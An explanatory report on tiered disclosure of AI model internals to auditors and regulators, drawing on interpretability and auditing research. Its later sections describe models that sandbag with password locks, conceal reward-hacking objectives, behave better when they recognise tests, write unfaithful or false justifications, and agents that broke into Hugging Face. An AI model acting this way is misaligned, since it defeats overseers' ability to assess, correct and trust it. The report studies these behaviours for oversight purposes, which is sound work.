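# Minimum transparency requirements for AI model internals under tiered disclosure

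## What are a model's internals, and who could be shown them?

Transparency requirements for AI model internals would oblige developers of advanced AI systems to let outsiders learn about the systems' inner workings as well as their behaviour. Most of these systems are large language models, programs such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude that take in text and produce more text. A company that builds one can examine every number inside it, while nearly everyone else can only type questions and read the answers. People disagree about how much more access to give, and to whom. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes auditors asking for more access and companies resisting it to protect trade secrets and privacy.

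One way to ease the dispute is tiered disclosure, which gives different people access to different information. We can see what there is to disclose by following a single short prompt through a model.

### From weights to reply

The correct continuation of the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is "Austin". Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of their own models processes this prompt, and it has since become a stock example. It works well as an example because the answer depends on the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the reply.

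Before it receives a prompt, a model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta offers for download, has about eight billion of them. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 16 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap memory stick. Anyone who has that file and the code to run it has the model. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, and nobody can look up "Austin" in them as they would in an encyclopaedia.

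Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may be split into "com", "put" and "ation". Each token is turned into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of Llama's size. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons process information within a single position (Anthropic, 2025). The numbers produced at each step are called activations. They are specific to the prompt, so changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" changes the activations but not the weights.

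Something like "Texas" appears among those activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the Dallas prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and identified 257 neurons that contributed heavily to the answer. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, with one activation per position. The researchers then chose 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, one of which they labelled "Texas". When they suppressed that group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses the Texas step to compute its answer, since removing the step changes the answer in the way one would predict.

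Finding neurons that matter usually requires another kind of internal number, the gradient. A gradient shows how much a chosen measure, such as how strongly the model favours "Austin", would change if a given weight, activation or input changed slightly. Developers compute gradients constantly during training. Ordinary replies don't require them, so an outsider can get them only if the developer makes the extra calculation possible or the outsider has a copy of the model.

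At the top of the stack the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and so log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The second quantity is the log-probability. In one row of results for the Dallas prompt, *ADAG* (2026) reports probabilities of 99.2 per cent for "Austin" and 0.7 per cent for "Texas", whose natural logarithms are about −0.008 and −5.0. The row seems to come from a run in which the researchers had disturbed one group of internal features, so it shows the form of the data but may not reflect the model's ordinary confidence. A sampling rule then selects one token. Its main setting, the temperature, controls how random the choice is; at zero, the rule always selects the highest-scoring token. The model adds the chosen token to the text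 and repeats the process for the next one.

A reasoning model generates a chain of thought before its final reply. For example, it might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before replying "Austin". Developers often hide the chain of thought from users or replace it with a summary. The model generates this text token by token, like any other output, and it may not accurately reflect the model's underlying computation.

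### What each kind of access would show

Suppose an outsider wants to know how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and read outputs, so she sees just the word "Austin". She can also try Miami and Chicago and score the answers. But a model that works out the answer by way of Texas would give her the same reply as one that has only memorized the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

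Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. She might learn that "Texas" came second and by what margin, or read the activations at one chosen layer. White-box access gives her all the activations, gradients and weights, so she can repeat the Llama experiment by finding the neurons that respond to Texas, turning them down and seeing how the answer changes.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to what surrounds the model, including its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. This report also uses the term for access to staff. With this access, our outsider could find out how often the training text mentions Dallas and Austin together, or whether the developer had already tested the model on state capitals and how it did, neither of which she could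 determine from activations.

Writers on AI borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing, but they don't agree on how to apply them. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) counts a classifier's probability score as grey-box access and notes that some people call access to the logit white-box, although neither requires seeing the weights and a single formula converts one number to the other. Longer taxonomies disagree about more important kinds of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to the raw chain of thought as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as grey-box. Taxonomies also differ on how to classify fine-tuning, which means training a finished model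 a little further.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | No fixed place | Black-box | Grey-box | A separate item |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box (as logits) | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box on custom data, white-box with a custom training objective | No fixed place | A separate permission |
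| Training data | Outside-the-box | Separate heading, "model information" | White-box | Outside-the-box |

In this report, access to selected activations is grey-box access, and access to the full set is white-box. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an auditor can run any white-box procedure through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They call it "de facto white-box" and class it as a very light shade of grey-box. This report treats it as white-box access, because being able to examine a model is separate from being able to copy its weights.

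The boxes also leave out gradations of access and the resources an auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues divide access into levels, starting with reply text, then token probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one from the output inward. They note that an auditor at any level still needs enough queries and computing power. Charnock and colleagues add that the auditor needs enough time.

### Disclosure, examination and custody

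People use "transparency" for at least three different acts. A developer can publish facts about a model, such as that it named the right capital for 49 of the 50 states (disclosure). The developer can also let someone run their own prompts on the model and, with deeper access, read its activations (examination). Or the developer can give someone a copy of the weights (custody).

NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency that advises the president, distinguishes disclosure from examination as "push" versus "pull". Developers push reports out to stakeholders, and stakeholders pull information from the system through access to it. The difference matters for trust because the developer chooses both the questions and the answers in a pushed report, while an examiner can ask about what the report leaves out.

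Unlike both, custody is permanent. Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that whoever gives information away cannot later revoke it or stop the recipient from passing it on. He also describes how researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Users who found a substitute for that code online could then use the model without restriction, so withholding it gave the researchers very little control over use.

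Who can trace the Dallas prompt through a model depends on who holds the weights. The Llama researchers needed no permission because Meta had already released the weights. Outsiders can do the same work on a closed model such as Claude only if the developer gives them access. Meta, however, can no longer take back the Llama weights it has released.

Researchers can examine a model's internals without seeing the numbers. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe (a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations) without viewing the activation values, and can switch off part of a model without knowing what values it held. A developer can therefore permit an experiment on its servers and return only the result. However, Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of internal numbers might allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so a rule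 that only forbids sharing the weights does not ensure that they stay in the developer's custody.

None of these three acts guarantees that anyone understands what they see. Understanding it takes interpretability work, which is slow even for a prompt of eight words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives readable labels for internal features that respond to the Dallas prompt. Some fit the prompt, such as "Texas (state)", "Dallas (city)" and "say capital city". Another is "capital (economics)", a feature that fires for loans and capital markets and has no obvious connection to a geography question. In the Llama study, too, altering one of the six groups, labelled "state", made no difference to the model's top answer. The labels are hypotheses, and some of them will be wrong. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post by a researcher who spent several days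 annotating the Dallas activations by hand, repeats an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst. A regulator who demanded the activations but employed no such analyst would have a large table of numbers it could not interpret.

### Four audiences

What each group might be shown depends on what it would do with the information. Members of the public, including people affected by a model's decisions, mostly need disclosure. NTIA points out that they may not know an AI system is being used, and so cannot contest what it did. Businesses that build products on a model need to know whether it suits their purpose; NTIA's example is an employer that must judge whether the data behind a hiring tool resemble its own applicants. Assessors, the outside people or bodies who test a model or check a developer's safety claims, need to examine it, and the argument over internals has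 mainly been about them. Regulators need enough to enforce the law, whether they look inside the model themselves or rely on an assessor's unedited report.

Assessors and regulators should be treated separately, because an assessor usually gets access on terms the developer has agreed to, while a regulator may have the power to require it. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers and expressly excludes regulators and law enforcement.

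Tiered disclosure gives these audiences different depths of information or access according to need, trust and risk. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks any such scheme into three choices: which part of the model to make accessible, how, and to which group. For the Dallas prompt, a developer might publish its test scores, offer log-probabilities to businesses, let a vetted assessor read activations on the developer's machines, and send the regulator the assessor's full findings. Nobody would receive the weights. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scheme for written reports, with a full version for the company's board and in some cases regulators, and a redacted or summarised one for everybody else. They use the word "transparency" only for fully public disclosure, and note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose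 AI also applies it to what companies tell a regulator in private. Others have since sorted access into numbered levels.

Kembery and colleagues caution against treating access as a single scale from closed to open. Opening one more component does not add a fixed amount of usefulness, and a user may be able to infer one component from access to another.

### Where the idea came from

Structured access was first meant to address a different problem, misuse. Shevlane was writing for developers who feared that people would use a published model to mass-produce disinformation, for example, and whose only other option was secrecy. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of his chapter from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that open release invites harmful use, while withholding a model stops outsiders from studying its safety. Shevlane observed that a model is both information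 and a tool, so a developer can let people use the tool through an online interface while keeping the file that would let them rebuild it. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users accessed over the internet under rules that OpenAI could tighten later.

Assessors were a side issue in that chapter, though he suggested that academics might run interpretability tests on a private model without being given a copy of it. Bucknall and Trager then asked what access safety researchers need. They sorted it into five kinds: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as training data. They examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 studied models that the researchers' own organisations had built, nine used openly released models and two used a mixture.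 None relied on a developer's interface alone, which suggests that such interfaces gave too little access for this work, although the sample leans towards industry because the search started from the publications of five AI companies and research groups. For evaluations of what models can do, the interviewees thought plain sampling was often enough for now, but doubted that it would remain so. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build special research interfaces, offering "minimally sufficient access" to people they had reason to trust.

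Casper and colleagues, including Bucknall, sharpened the idea in January 2024. They wrote that audits of leading proprietary models had so far relied mainly on black-box access, which they considered inadequate for rigorous work. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. An auditor who sees only the finished system cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box and outside-the-box access when the stakes warranted it, either on the developer's premises or through secure interfaces. They also wanted every audit to state what access the auditors had.

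Black-box access also had defenders. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published in October 2024, called it the minimum that any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and works whatever the system's design. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. Their paper is more open to criticism for its evidence. It surveys techniques that deeper access makes possible, but it does not give two teams different access to the same model and count what each finds. Experiments of that sort came later.

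## What can an assessor learn from internals that outputs do not show?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an assessor gains from deeper access to the same model. They also varied two other resources, because an assessor who cannot look inside a model may be able to compensate by asking it more questions or analysing its answers with better tools.

### Access, data and compute

In these experiments, a small neural network called a probe stood in for the assessor. It received whatever the assessor could see and returned a verdict. Access (ℓ) followed the levels described earlier, from the output alone inward through the hidden layers. Data (n) was the number of queries. Compute (p) was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe, which represented the sophistication of the assessor's tool.

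For each combination of the three, Goyal and colleagues trained probes, scored them on cases held back from training, and kept the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). A level curve joins all the combinations that reach the same score c:

{(ℓ, n, p) : P(ℓ, n, p) = c}.

All points on the curve are combinations of access and data that give an assessor the same result. If an assessor with little access and a lot of data is on the same curve as one with a lot of access and little data, then either resource can replace the other, and the curve shows how much of one is needed to make up for less of the other. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, access to more layers makes no difference.

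Drawing such a curve requires full access to the model and the right answer to every test case. A working assessor has neither, so she would have to rely on curves researchers had drawn for other models and hope that the model she was assessing behaved similarly.

### Fairness and substituted responses

Consider a classifier that accepts or rejects applicants. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

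Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

where f(x) is the prediction for applicant x and A marks the group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and had the probe estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Opening the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use them.

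This is expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs. An assessor can estimate it by comparing answers from each group, without examining any activations. The standard error of that estimate is at most 0.10 with 50 answers per group and at most 0.01 with 5,000.

Outputs are much less useful when the developer tampers with them. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant, and the developer gives the assessor the model's response to a similar applicant whom it accepted. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small classifiers. For each substitute, they chose an input that was as close as possible to the original but received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe had to distinguish the genuine responses from the substituted ones.

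The probe was scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen substituted response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

With only the bare prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. "Accepted" is an answer the model might well have given, and nothing in the word reveals which applicant it was about. Averaged over the data and compute settings, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. This makes access the most valuable of the three resources here, but the increments bring the average only to about 0.69. (The average includes probes that trained on a single query per classifier,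 and these did little better than chance.)

How much access the assessor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a cruder version, the developer substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction and ignored confidence. The raw score alone then detected the substitutions almost perfectly, because the substitutes lay near the classifier's decision boundary and had scores close to zero. A more careful developer than the simulated one might forge activations to match the original query. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing an output but did not test it.

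### Lies, and an exchange rate

The lie-detection experiment used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, for example, Llama denied that Bishkek was a city and said it was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model reliably got the statement right under neutral conditions. The probe received the user's question and the model's reply, but not the hidden instruction.

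The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, did as well as the best neural probe in almost every case. An assessor's tools can therefore be very simple, at least for this task.

Data helped most when the hidden layers stayed closed. With the reply text and log-probabilities but no hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts gave an average AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92. So opening one layer was worth more than a thirtyfold increase in data. The rate varied considerably from model to model, as the mean scores for the largest probe show:

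| Model | No hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | Transcripts with one layer that match 3,000 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | About 180 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | Slightly over 100 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | Fewer than 100 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | Fewer than 100 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | Fewer than 100 |

The ratio is about 17 to 1 for Mistral, just under 30 to 1 for Gemma, and higher than the experiment could measure for the other two. We can only roughly guess the average. Going from 1,800 to 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer raised the score by 0.013. If each further increase of the same proportion added as much, matching the 0.924 would take about 6,600 transcripts, a ratio of 66 to 1. But the gains were already slowing, and the 3,000 transcripts covered every statement set aside for training, so more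 transcripts of this sort might never close the gap.

Log-probabilities with 1,000 transcripts (0.871) slightly outperformed reply text alone with 3,000 (0.863), so access to them is worth at least a threefold increase in data. Opening all the sampled layers gave 0.981 with 560 transcripts, about a fifth of the 3,000 that gave the same result with one layer, though scores at that level had little room to improve. A developer reluctant to open the whole model could offer one late layer and still give an assessor most of the benefit on this task, but not on the substitution task, where the layer nearest the input also helped.

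The fairness and substitution experiments used tiny classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, and nobody knows how far the results apply to large language models. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs, selected on the test set, which overstates the probe's performance. In one setting, using Mistral with reply text only, the mean score was 0.777 and the best was 0.806. The table reports means, so it avoids this problem. Goyal and colleagues note that their scores are lower bounds, because other audit methods might do better with the same resources. Their scale of access goes no further than reading activations. An assessor with white-box access can also compute gradients and change activations, but the experiment does not measure the benefit of either.

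### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

An assessor will rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested their probes, which were trained on instructed lies, on lies that arose in other ways, without retraining them. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 with all the sampled layers and the most data.

The probes caught some of the new lies more easily than others. Llama's probe scored 0.81 when the model claimed a trait opposite to the one it normally claimed. In another setting, the user stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely said it did not. Llama's probe scored 0.56 on these lies and Qwen's scored 0.87. When the model chose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probes did no better than guessing, with scores of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

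Access to hidden layers still gave better scores than the reply text in most of these cases. For Mistral's false denials of knowledge, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.68. But on the multiple-choice lies, scores for Llama and Mistral were highest with log-probabilities and fell as hidden layers were opened. Once any hidden layer was open, more training data also reduced performance on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. The likely cause is overfitting, because a probe with more inputs can fit the one kind of lie in its training set more closely.

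A more worrying explanation is that the probe may have learned to detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie. To obtain the activations, the researchers ran each transcript through the model again with the hidden instruction included, so the activations may carry traces of that instruction. Goyal and colleagues raise this possibility, and point out that Llama's probe transferred best to the setting in which some prompts also told the model to lie. If so, the 0.13 gain and the exchange rate both overstate how much a hidden layer would help an assessor detect lies from a model that lies without instructions, though it is unclear by how much.

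### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a secret and another group tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in 2025, using a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led teams to the objective, while the team that could only query the model failed.

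This game is weak evidence for white-box access, though people often cite it. It involved one model and four teams. It also combined access to the weights with access to the training data, which is outside-the-box access. A developer could grant either without the other, but we can't tell from the result which one made the difference.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem, which was to detect models that sandbag, or conceal an ability during a test. A "red team" prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which underperformed unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, meant to arouse suspicion. A "blue team" of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which versions were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different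 prompts and run probes on the activations, but they could not train the models.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three harmless models. Reading outputs failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model, which made their poor answers look natural. Probes did better, correctly detecting deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But double negatives also triggered the probes, so the blue team had contradictory evidence and no good way to decide what to trust.

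In a second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, which exposed the one the team had missed. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. But an assessor who wants to measure a model's true capability can remove any sandbagging without proving that it was there. For that purpose, permission to fine-tune proved more useful than permission to read activations. However, Taylor and colleagues expect password-locked models to be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

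Games with human players are expensive, and a player who has learned the answer can't replay the same game. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the players with an AI agent built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours (such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests), two ways of instilling the behaviour, and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and won if any of its ten final guesses was right.

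With ordinary chat alone, the agent won 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools were black-box. One had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using varied openings written by a helper model, and raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. Two others reached 53.2 per cent, by having the model write the user's next message, and 51.6 per cent, by supplying the first words of the model's reply.

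The five white-box tools gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and that had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with the tools than with chat alone. The worst tool, which added an "honesty" direction to the model's activations, cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because it led models to confess to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

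The comparison is weaker evidence against requiring access to internals than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the agent used its tools poorly. In one case, the model's secret was that it faked solutions to programming tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features with readable labels, found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a stronger agent might have followed up on those features. Second, the tools that performed best also need more access than a public chat window gives. The assessor must be able to write the start of the model's reply or bypass the chat format, and a developer can refuse that access just as it can refuse access to internals.

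The hardest models in the set are probably the most informative for policy. The researchers instilled the behaviour in these models through example conversations, then used the stronger training against confession. The average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool of either type beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. This suggests that someone determined to hide a behaviour could hide it from both kinds of assessor, or at least from the one tested here.

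### When a model recognises the test

Assessors who rely on a behavioural test assume that the model would act the same way outside it. If the model can detect that it is being tested, good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. The model may write that it suspects a test, but it may also leave this out, and developers have begun to look for signs of this suspicion in its activations.

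Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers one such search. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the primary behavioural test suite, Anthropic's analysis of activations suggested that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough, along with its other evidence, for it to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

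The analysis detected no awareness in 83.0 per cent of conversational turns and was ambiguous in 9.4 per cent. In 6.5 per cent, the activations suggested awareness that the text did not mention, and in 0.8 per cent, the text mentioned awareness but the activations showed no sign of it. If the remaining 0.3 per cent are turns that showed both, someone reading only the text would have caught about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness.

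The same numbers also show a weakness in the internal method. On that reading, the model openly mentioned a test in 1.1 per cent of turns, and the analysis of activations missed most of these mentions (0.8 per cent of turns). There were also more ambiguous turns than clear ones. The 29 per cent is therefore a rough indication, though reading transcripts could not have produced it.

An assessor can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing its internal representation of being in a test and seeing whether it acts differently. Detecting the awareness is not enough to show this. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in other recent models. This finding is more important than the detection of awareness because it suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in the tests depended on recognising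 them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the same kind of intervention and its effects in longer audits and in "honeypot" scenarios, which offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

The effect is not always large. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, also released in 2026, showed concerning hints of test awareness and a tendency to reason about how its answers would be graded, but that the effects on its behaviour were only modest. In all these cases, the developer examined its own model and chose what to publish. An outsider with black-box access could not reproduce the analysis or notice if the developer had left it out.

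### Is interpretability too unreliable to require?

This evidence, even if accurate, may not justify a legal duty. The probes that detected instructed lies almost perfectly often did little better than chance on other lies. The probes in the sandbagging game gave wrong readings on double negatives. Goyal and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones. A regulator who acted on such readings would risk punishing honest developers and, perhaps worse, reassuring the public about dishonest ones.

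The problem gets worse when what an assessor is looking for is rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie, and a probe catches 95 per cent of lies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies. Among 100,000 replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies and flag 4,995 honest replies. This performance corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.99, if the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.67 and the same rate of false alarms, the probe would catch about 15 lies. In both cases nearly all the flagged replies would be honest, so the flags would not be a sound basis for a fine.

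This is a strong argument against making a developer's legal position depend on a probe's score, but a weaker one against giving assessors access to internals. Black-box methods failed even more badly in the sandbagging game, yet nobody concludes that assessors should stop reading outputs. Unreliable evidence can still be useful if assessors can check it another way.

One model in the *AuditBench* experiments was quietly sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which brought up features about AI governance and criticism of government. The features were not proof by themselves, but the agent used them to choose what to ask about, and the model's answers to ordinary questions then confirmed the suspicion. Here too, though, a black-box tool did better, succeeding in 15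 of 16 runs. For another model, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, none of the white-box tools helped.

Developers already use internals in this exploratory way. When assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried out sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (maps of which internal features influence which others) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations) as tools for investigating its behaviour. If these methods help a company decide whether its own model is safe, they would probably be of some use to an assessor. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw white-box output was too long and noisy for their agent to use until they had filtered it in several stages. An assessor with a week of access and no prepared tools might learn very little from it.

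### Which questions need internals

An assessor can sort audit questions by whether unlimited queries to the model would settle them. Queries would settle questions about a fairness gap, an error rate, or how often a model refuses a certain type of request. To answer these, the assessor needs many queries and assurance that the answers come from the model under audit. If she has reason to doubt that they do, the substitution experiment suggests that she needs to look further into the model than its outputs, or run the model herself.

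It is less clear whether internals help assessors find rare behaviour. Enough queries would reveal a secret loyalty, but nobody can try every prompt. Good black-box tools currently find more of these behaviours than white-box tools do. However, Charnock and colleagues cite other research in which assessors attacked a model more effectively with access to its activations than with queries alone. The best choice of tools therefore probably depends on the behaviour and on who is looking for it.

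In tests for dangerous capabilities, a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest letting assessors query a version that does not refuse, with the external filters switched off. That is still black-box access. Log-probabilities can make the measurements less noisy, and the model's written reasoning can help assessors distinguish refusal from inability. If the model might be sandbagging, the evidence so far favours fine-tuning it over reading its activations.

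The case for examining internals is strongest when two models could give identical answers for different reasons. For example, one of them might not believe what it says, or might behave well only when it recognises a test. Activations from a single late layer added a good deal to what outputs showed about lying, though mostly for familiar kinds of lies. For test recognition, the most informative experiment suppressed a representation and observed how behaviour changed, which requires an assessor to be able to alter activations as well as read them.

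## Can a model's written reasoning stand in for its internal states?

An assessor can read a model's chain of thought without the special tools, practice and developer's help needed to read activations. This makes it the easiest inside view for a developer to share, and it is relevant to some of the same questions. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model recognised a test, while OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected one. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that OpenAI's models wrote this in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent.

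These numbers cover only the suspicions that appear in the models' written reasoning. Whether that text can replace inspecting the activations depends on how much it leaves out and whether outsiders can see it.

### Why developers hold it back

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced the reasoning model o1 in 2024, reported that o1 did better the longer it spent thinking. A competitor who collected enough of that thinking could train its own model to imitate it, a practice called distillation. According to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), OpenAI hid the raw text to keep it from rivals and gave users only a high-level overview. Developers who built on the models then had trouble seeing how a model had reached an answer and adjusting their prompts. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival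 reasoning model, OpenAI began showing a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning. OpenAI later said that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, as the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

There is also a safety reason to keep the reasoning text from the public. Unedited reasoning can include material that the developer would never allow in an answer. If the developer published it, they would want it to look presentable and might train the model to make it so. The reasoning would then be poor evidence of the model's internal states.

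Both reasons apply less strongly to assessors, who read a limited number of transcripts under contract. Summaries are also of little use to them, because when a summary contains no plan to cheat, an assessor can't tell whether the model never wrote one or the summary left it out.

### Why the text can be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for reading a model's written reasoning. The paper has about forty authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Monitorability is the degree to which someone can identify a particular aspect of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Korbak and colleagues thought chains of thought offered a real chance to catch a model's intent to misbehave, though some misbehaviour would go undetected, as it does with every known method of oversight. They called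 this opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affected it.

The main reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative is that the model sometimes needs it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it must produce its next token, so on a hard enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. The Dallas prompt is far too easy to require written reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B worked out Texas and then Austin without writing down the intermediate step.

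Written reasoning has also proved useful in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an investigation by outside researchers and wrote that it would have been badly hampered without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

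### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to test questions. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of Texas, but switches to "Houston" when the prompt mentions that a professor favours Houston. The hint changed the answer, so the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The faithfulness score is the share of hint-driven answers where the chain of thought mentions the hint.

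Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints. In the Houston example, a model might argue that the largest city must be the capital.

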